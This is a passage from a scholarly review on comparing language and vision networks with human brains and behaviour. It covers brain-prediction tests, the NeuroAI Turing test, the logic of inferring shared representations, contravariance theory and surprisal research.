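*Do Language Models Align with Brains?: Prediction Scores Are Not Enough* (Jia, 2026) sets stricter requirements. It reanalyses recordings from Brain Treebank (electrodes in the brains of 10 people), Podcast ECoG (electrodes on the brain's surface in nine people) and MEG-MASC (magnetic fields measured outside the heads of 11 people). It tests six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

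Jia compared each network with simple features and with strict controls. The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, random features that drift as slowly as the network's, the network's activations shifted in time, and its activations for text with the words shuffled. "Passed" in the table means that the network passed these comparisons.

| Requirement | Positive result before controls | Passed |
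|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out recordings | 35 of 414 | 0 |
| Match recording sites in the same pattern as another part of the brain does | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Predict worse when information such as surprisal is removed, especially for matching brain responses | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
| Reach a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings | 809 of 2,304 | 0 |

None of the 146 combinations of dataset, model, language feature, brain region and time window in the final analysis met any of the requirements. To check that the method could detect a real match, Jia treated one brain recording as if it were a network. In Brain Treebank, recordings from different sessions passed the pattern test in 744 of 864 comparisons. In Podcast ECoG, recordings from different people failed the test overall, so a network's failure on that dataset is only weak evidence that the network differs from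 the brain.

The other failures are also less informative than they seem. Only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero before any comparison with controls, so the networks mostly failed to predict the recordings at all. In MEG-MASC, which supplied most of the comparisons, the average score in the removal test was already about zero, so removing information could not show what a successful prediction depended on.

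Beating the best of several controls is also difficult when scores are noisy. Suppose a network's true score is one standard error above the true scores of eight controls, and all nine measured scores have independent errors of that size. The network would beat the best control only about 36% of the time. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb real language-related activity and that larger models might pass. The results from Hadidi and colleagues are stronger evidence for Jia's subtitle, because GPT2-XL did predict those recordings, but a baseline with no language in it did just as well under random splits.

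### As close as one brain is to another

A prediction score can rank networks, but it doesn't show how high a score is good enough. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard that extends Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if its conversation could pass for a person's. The new test also requires that a network's internal representations differ from a brain's by no more than brains differ from each other.

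The researcher chooses a measure M, such as the mismatch between two tables of distances, and calculates two sets of values:

Δ_brains = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)} for every pair of people i and j, and
Δ_network = {M(X_network, Xᵢ)} for every person i.

The network passes if a statistical test shows no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger. If three people's brains are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 apart, a network at distances of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.39 from them would pass, while one at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 would fail.

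In this example, the result depends entirely on the second condition, because a rank test with only three distances in each set cannot find a difference significant at the 5% level, however far away the network is. An equivalence test, for which the researcher decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable, would be stricter.

Agreement between individuals' brains gives researchers a target that accounts for differences between people. A noise ceiling based on repeated recordings of one brain is usually higher because it excludes those differences. Feather and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. They find that image networks reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals on some common tests, including recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex and human fMRI responses to natural images. Networks still fall short for hearing, language and physical understanding.

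A network that passes has only been shown to be indistinguishable from another brain on the chosen measure in that dataset. Feather and colleagues accept that networks can pass too easily when recordings are few or noisy, and they would respond by collecting data that are harder to match. They also treat each measure as a separate test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that rankings of vision networks change with the measure, and proposes that a network should also reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain regions.

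A network could also pass while lacking something that all people share. Suppose each person's representation is a common average plus personal differences with a squared size of σ². If those differences are unrelated between people, the squared distance between two people is 2σ². If a network equals the average plus an unrelated error of squared size e², its squared distance from each person is σ² + e², so it is at least as close as another person whenever e² is no larger than σ². The distances do not show what the error is, and it might be the absence of a feature that every brain represents but that accounts for little of the variance, like the hard features in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained.

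The test also requires the network to behave like people, and this requirement would expose some missing features, as the metamer experiments did. But even a network that matched people in both behaviour and geometry might use a different process, such as comparing items with prototypes while people compare them with exemplars.

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue that a language model explains how people actually use language only if it takes the same kind of input as people, broadly predicts their behaviour, and has internal workings that correspond to neural mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. Similar activity alone is therefore not enough, in their view. They argue that current models do not meet these conditions but can still show what is possible, for example that a grammatical pattern can be learned without an innate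 rule for it.

### Judgments that contain more than the recordings

Matching a brain recording may also be the wrong target if the recording omits part of the mental representation. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013), 16 people arranged 96 photographs of objects by similarity. The study compared their arrangements with existing recordings of activity in the inferior temporal cortex of four other people and two monkeys who had seen the same photographs.

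The distances in human inferior temporal cortex correlated with the judged distances at 0.39. Both sets of distances separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from bodies, but the judgments separated humans from other animals, and natural from artificial objects, more strongly. The overall geometry of human inferior temporal cortex was closer to that of monkey inferior temporal cortex than to that of the human judgments.

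Peterson and colleagues cite this finding when they argue that neural representations are not necessarily the best standard for mental ones. A network that matched inferior temporal cortex perfectly would miss some of the structure in people's judgments, and a network that captured this structure might get a lower brain score as a result. The extra structure may come from other brain regions, as Mur and colleagues suggest, or from patterns too fine for fMRI to detect, since it averages the activity of many neurons in each voxel.

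A researcher could compare both measurements with different layers of a network. If the network develops its representations as people do, one layer should match inferior temporal cortex, and a later one should separate humans from other animals more strongly, as people's judgments do.

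## What a match allows one to infer

If a network represents things as people do, it should behave like people on tasks that depend on the representation. Many networks do behave like people on some measure, so it is tempting to conclude that they share the representation. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this does not follow. The argument would be:

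1. If the network works as the mind does, it will behave like people.
2. The network behaves like people.
3. Therefore, the network works as the mind does.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

The argument would be valid if its first step were reversed to say that any network that matches human data must work as the mind does. Guest and Martin find this kind of reasoning in published claims about networks and brains, but doubt that anyone believes the premise when it is spelled out. It implies that a network that does not work like people cannot match their data. Yet a network can match people on ordinary photographs and still call a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that people can't see. Researchers usually respond to such failures by proposing to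 improve the network, without counting them as evidence against the earlier claim of similarity. Some authors say only that a match suggests the network "may" be a good analogue of the mind, which Guest and Martin accept as a weaker, probabilistic claim.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

A match between a neural network and people does not establish that they share mental representations, because different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin compare a clockwork clock with a digital one that looks identical from the front. You can read the time from either clock, but you can't learn how one works by examining the other. Someone who assumed that they had the same mechanism might wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

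In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson applied a similar argument to mental representations. Psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine objects using something like pictures or something like written descriptions. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further one drawing is turned from the other, as though they were rotating a mental picture at a steady speed. At 60° per second, an extra 120° would add two seconds. But a person might store a list of the object's parts and their directions, and update the directions in small steps. If she updated them by 60° per second, her response times would be the same as if she were rotating a picture.

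Anderson argued that such an alternative is generally available. Suppose a theory applies a process P to a representation R, and f translates R into another form without losing information. A rival theory can store f(R) and use the process

P′ = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹,

which translates the representation back, applies P, and translates the result into the new form. With a matching change to the response rule, both theories predict the same responses. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not settle whether people use pictures or descriptions, although physiological evidence might.

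A rival theory may be much less plausible, since it needs a process designed to reproduce the first theory's predictions. But some rivals are as simple as the original. For example, an evenly spaced number line that becomes less precise for large numbers predicts the same effects as a logarithmic one.

### Similar predictions, different layers

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) looks inside three small language models that psychologists often use to study reading. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the words before it, while RoBERTa fills in missing words. The study used 3,085 unfinished sentences that people had completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Popular answers included "hive" and "swarm".

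Pythia's final layer matched the human completions best, with a correlation of 0.45 between its probability for each word and the share of people who gave that word. GPT-2 did nearly as well, and the two models' probabilities correlated with each other at 0.92. RoBERTa matched the completions less well, so GPT-2 and Pythia are the better pair for testing whether similar predictions require similar representations.

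The researchers examined earlier layers with the logit lens, which applies to an intermediate layer's activations the step that normally turns the final layer's activations into word probabilities. The probability of likely completions rose gradually through Pythia's layers but changed sharply at GPT-2's last layer.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also checked how many of each layer's ten most probable guesses were real words, using 2,398 sentence beginnings from another dataset. Pythia's early layers mostly guessed strings such as brackets and other punctuation, and the proportion of words rose until about the tenth of 13 layers. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words at every layer, though often common ones such as "the". RoBERTa's early and late layers guessed words, but its middle layers produced fragments. They conclude that the models reach their predictions by very different computations and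 that psychologists should not treat the models as interchangeable.

Part of the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia may come from the method. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to turn words into activations and activations back into words, so the logit lens can read even its first layer. Pythia uses separate tables, so its early layers might contain similar information in a form that the lens can't read. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues link the low proportion of words to these separate tables. Comparing the distances among the same sentences in both models would help show whether the models represent the sentences differently or only store similar representations in different forms.

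### Evidence without proof

A match can support a hypothesis without proving it. How strongly it does depends on how likely the match would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a network shares a particular representation with people. The table compares two tests, using made-up probabilities.

| Test | Chance of passing if shared | Chance of passing if not shared | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
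|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Diagnostic result | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% | 10% |

If a network passes the ordinary test, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it shares the representation from 20% to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66, or 27%. Networks are more likely to pass this test than the diagnostic one, whether or not they share the representation. Passing the diagnostic test is much stronger evidence because a network that didn't share the representation would be unlikely to pass it.

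If they were independent, six ordinary matches would raise the belief to 74%, nearly as much as one diagnostic result would. But a network that passes one similarity test by separating broad categories will probably pass others in the same way, so the later matches add little evidence.

The calculation also shows why researchers should not ignore failures, since a match should raise their belief only if a failure would lower it. A researcher who raises her belief from 20% to 27% after an ordinary match should be prepared to lower it to 6% after a failure.

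Guest and Martin anticipate a reply of this kind. They note that inferring the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. Using probabilities does not remove this problem, because the 0.6 in the table depends on what else might produce the match, and a researcher who has not thought of the alternatives can't estimate it well. She can improve the estimate by running the test on systems known to work differently, as Dujmović and colleagues did with networks that relied on a single pixel.

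### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

Another reply is that there are fewer alternatives when a task is hard. A network could tell one photograph of a dog from one of a ship using almost any pixel that differs between them, but to recognize dogs and ships in any photograph, it needs features that persist across changes in position, lighting and background. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. If this is right, a match in performance on a hard task is evidence of an internal match.

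*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves versions of the principle for certain networks. It distinguishes two kinds of agreement between layers. In weak alignment, a linear transformation, possibly with a constant shift, turns one network's activations into the other's. In strong alignment, each unit in one network also has a counterpart in the other, apart from differences in scale. Its first theorem is that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the units the task uses.

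Units apply a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, and two networks can stay aligned after this step only if their units already matched before it. Suppose one network's units compute x and y, and another's compute x + y and x − y. Before the non-linear step, a linear transformation converts either pair into the other. After it, the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, −3) both give (0, 0) in the first network, but give (0, 0) and (0, 2) in the second. No transformation of the first network's output can recover the difference between the two inputs.

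The theorem also gives a minimum amount of agreement. If every good solution must use at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of the units will have counterparts. A second theorem shows that weak alignment at the final layer implies that earlier layers match too, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter settings.

These results apply to minimal networks, which have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to check whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether learning avoids the exceptional settings. The second theorem also assumes that the final layers agree. When they agree only approximately, the mismatch can grow with each step back to an earlier layer. If it can triple at each step, it can be 81 times as large four layers earlier. Metamers and controversial stimuli show that people and networks can disagree considerably even about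 the final answer.

Strongly aligned networks can still differ in the distances between their representations. If one network has one unit for colour and one for shape, while another has nine copies of the colour unit and one shape unit, colour counts three times as much as shape in the second network's distances. Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose removing such redundancy before using representational similarity analysis.

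Grujičić doubts that networks trained on a task are constrained enough to reveal the brain's mechanism, and argues that the choice of similarity measure matters. For example, the activation patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have zero dissimilarity when it is measured as one minus their correlation, but are 3.7 apart in Euclidean distance. Each measure rests on a different assumption about which aspect of the activity carries the information, and the comparison does not determine which assumption is right for object recognition.

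### Convergence between networks

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* lists their three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a shared solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

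The formal argument is based on how often events occur together. If two events each happen 10% of the time and both happen 4% of the time, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Photographs and texts that recorded the same events perfectly would contain the same ratio, so networks that learned these ratios would learn the same pattern of similarities. But real texts record events imperfectly, because people write about things that never happened and leave out much that is obvious.

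There is evidence that some structure is shared. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to category names using only the similarities among the images and among the names, with no paired examples. Their method classified 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The same paper accepts that networks share structure but rejects the idea that it is the fundamental structure of reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours in their respective language models, although dragons do not exist. The shared structure might instead come from the training methods, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. If it comes from human brains through human writing, networks could still share it with people, but the match would not show that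 the structure is the only good solution to a hard task.

The case for convergence may also be weaker for language than for vision. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss an objection from the linguist Philip Resnik, who argues that language is hard partly because it combines very different subproblems. He also points out that sharks and dolphins catch prey in different ways, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process the parts of language together, and that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from studying sharks. The scientists probably would, but they could learn from how the animals differ, so a useful comparison is not evidence that two systems share a mechanism.

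*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a case where people and models gave similar ratings but responded differently to context. Jang and colleagues asked people and models to rate how natural sentences sounded. Without a picture, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. When a picture came first, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly did. In earlier research, people's ratings did move towards the middle when a passage of text came first. Jang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to ignore a picture than a text when they judge a sentence.

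A supporter of contravariance could reply that people and models were not solving the same task. Lappin suggests that people filter information because their memory is limited, whereas models can retain much more of it. If memory limits count as part of the task, the principle predicts convergence only between systems with similar limits. It would then be less informative about whether current language models and people represent things in the same way.

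### From the network to the cognitive model to the person

A cognitive model can connect a network to people if both use the model's representation and process, but each case needs its own evidence. Researchers can test whether the network uses them by altering its activations. The evidence that people use them comes from behaviour and brain recordings.

If a researcher is 90% sure that a network categorizes with exemplars, but only 50% sure that people do, and the two claims are independent, she should be 45% sure that both do. More experiments on the network could raise this to at most 50%. If people turn out not to use exemplars, the network might still share some other representation with them, but the exemplar model would no longer be evidence that it does.

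Good fits do not add up to a match between the network and people either. Suppose a cognitive model's predictions correlate at 0.8 with a network's responses and at 0.8 with people's. The correlation between the network and people could be as low as

0.8 × 0.8 − √(1 − 0.8²) · √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.28,

because the model may capture different parts of each. If both correlations were 0.7, the network's responses might not correlate with people's at all. Researchers should therefore also compare the network with people directly.

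Research on surprisal shows how a dispute over the human model weakens the inference from a match. In one version of the theory, reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, so raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 saves as much time as raising it from 0.1 to 1. In another, reading time depends linearly on the probability, so the second increase saves ten times as much. A third view combines the two. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues note that researchers have tested hundreds of language models partly to settle this question, often without saying why one model should be a better account of readers than another.

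They also describe an error in a set of reading times that more than 120 papers have cited. The original release paired the times with words one position away from the correct ones, yet surprisal had seemed to predict the times well. The earlier results may still have some value, since a difficult word can also slow reading of the next one. But if a measure can predict reading times that are paired with the wrong words, its success is weak evidence for a theory of what happens at each word.

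Surprisal has a further limitation as a link to mental representations. Some of its supporters say the theory applies whatever representations a reader uses, because its equation includes only the word and its context, and they consider this an advantage. If they are right, a network could match reading times perfectly and we still would not know whether it represents sentences as readers do.

### Comparing networks that differ in one respect

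Shah and colleagues set out four stages for testing a foundation model (a large pretrained network, such as a language model) as a model of cognition. Their example is a reasoning test in which people work out the missing shape in a grid.

1. **Adapt the task.** Researchers replace each shape with digits for its type, size and colour, so that a language model can read the grid. The digits must preserve the relations that make the original puzzle hard.
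2. **State the linking hypothesis.** The model's answer might correspond to a person's answer, or its surprisal at the correct answer to the person's difficulty.
3. **Compare with people.** Researchers check accuracy and errors, especially in the conditions where theories of reasoning make different predictions.
4. **Compare models.** They vary the network's design or training, or remove a component, and see whether the match disappears.

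The first three stages can show that one network matches people. According to Shah and colleagues, this proves at most that such a network can produce the behaviour. In the fourth stage, researchers investigate which features of the network are necessary for that behaviour.

Comparing existing networks often doesn't show why one matches people better than another, because the networks differ in many ways at once. GPT-2 and Pythia, which are trained to predict the next word, predicted human completions better than RoBERTa did, but this does not show that people read by predicting the next word. The networks also differ in training data and design, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point out that any of these differences might explain the result.

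Training networks that differ in only one respect would help explain differences in their scores. Suppose a network that predicts the next word scores 0.45 after training on web pages, and one that fills in missing words scores 0.35 after training on books. Either the task or the text could explain the gap. If swapping the texts changed the scores to 0.36 and 0.44 respectively, the text would explain nearly all of it. The BabyLM challenge, which Shah and colleagues recommend as an example, limits the amount and kind of text that networks learn from to make their training more like a child's.

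Changing one feature can still have several effects. A network trained on less text may match people less well because it is worse at the task, so the researcher should also compare networks with similar accuracy. A feature that one kind of network needs may also be unnecessary in another kind or in people.

Researchers can also use these comparisons to estimate the probability that a network without the representation in question would pass the diagnostic test, which the Bayesian argument requires. For example, they could train 20 equally accurate networks that lack the representation and give them all the test. If only one passed, 0.05 would be a reasonable estimate, at least for networks of that kind.
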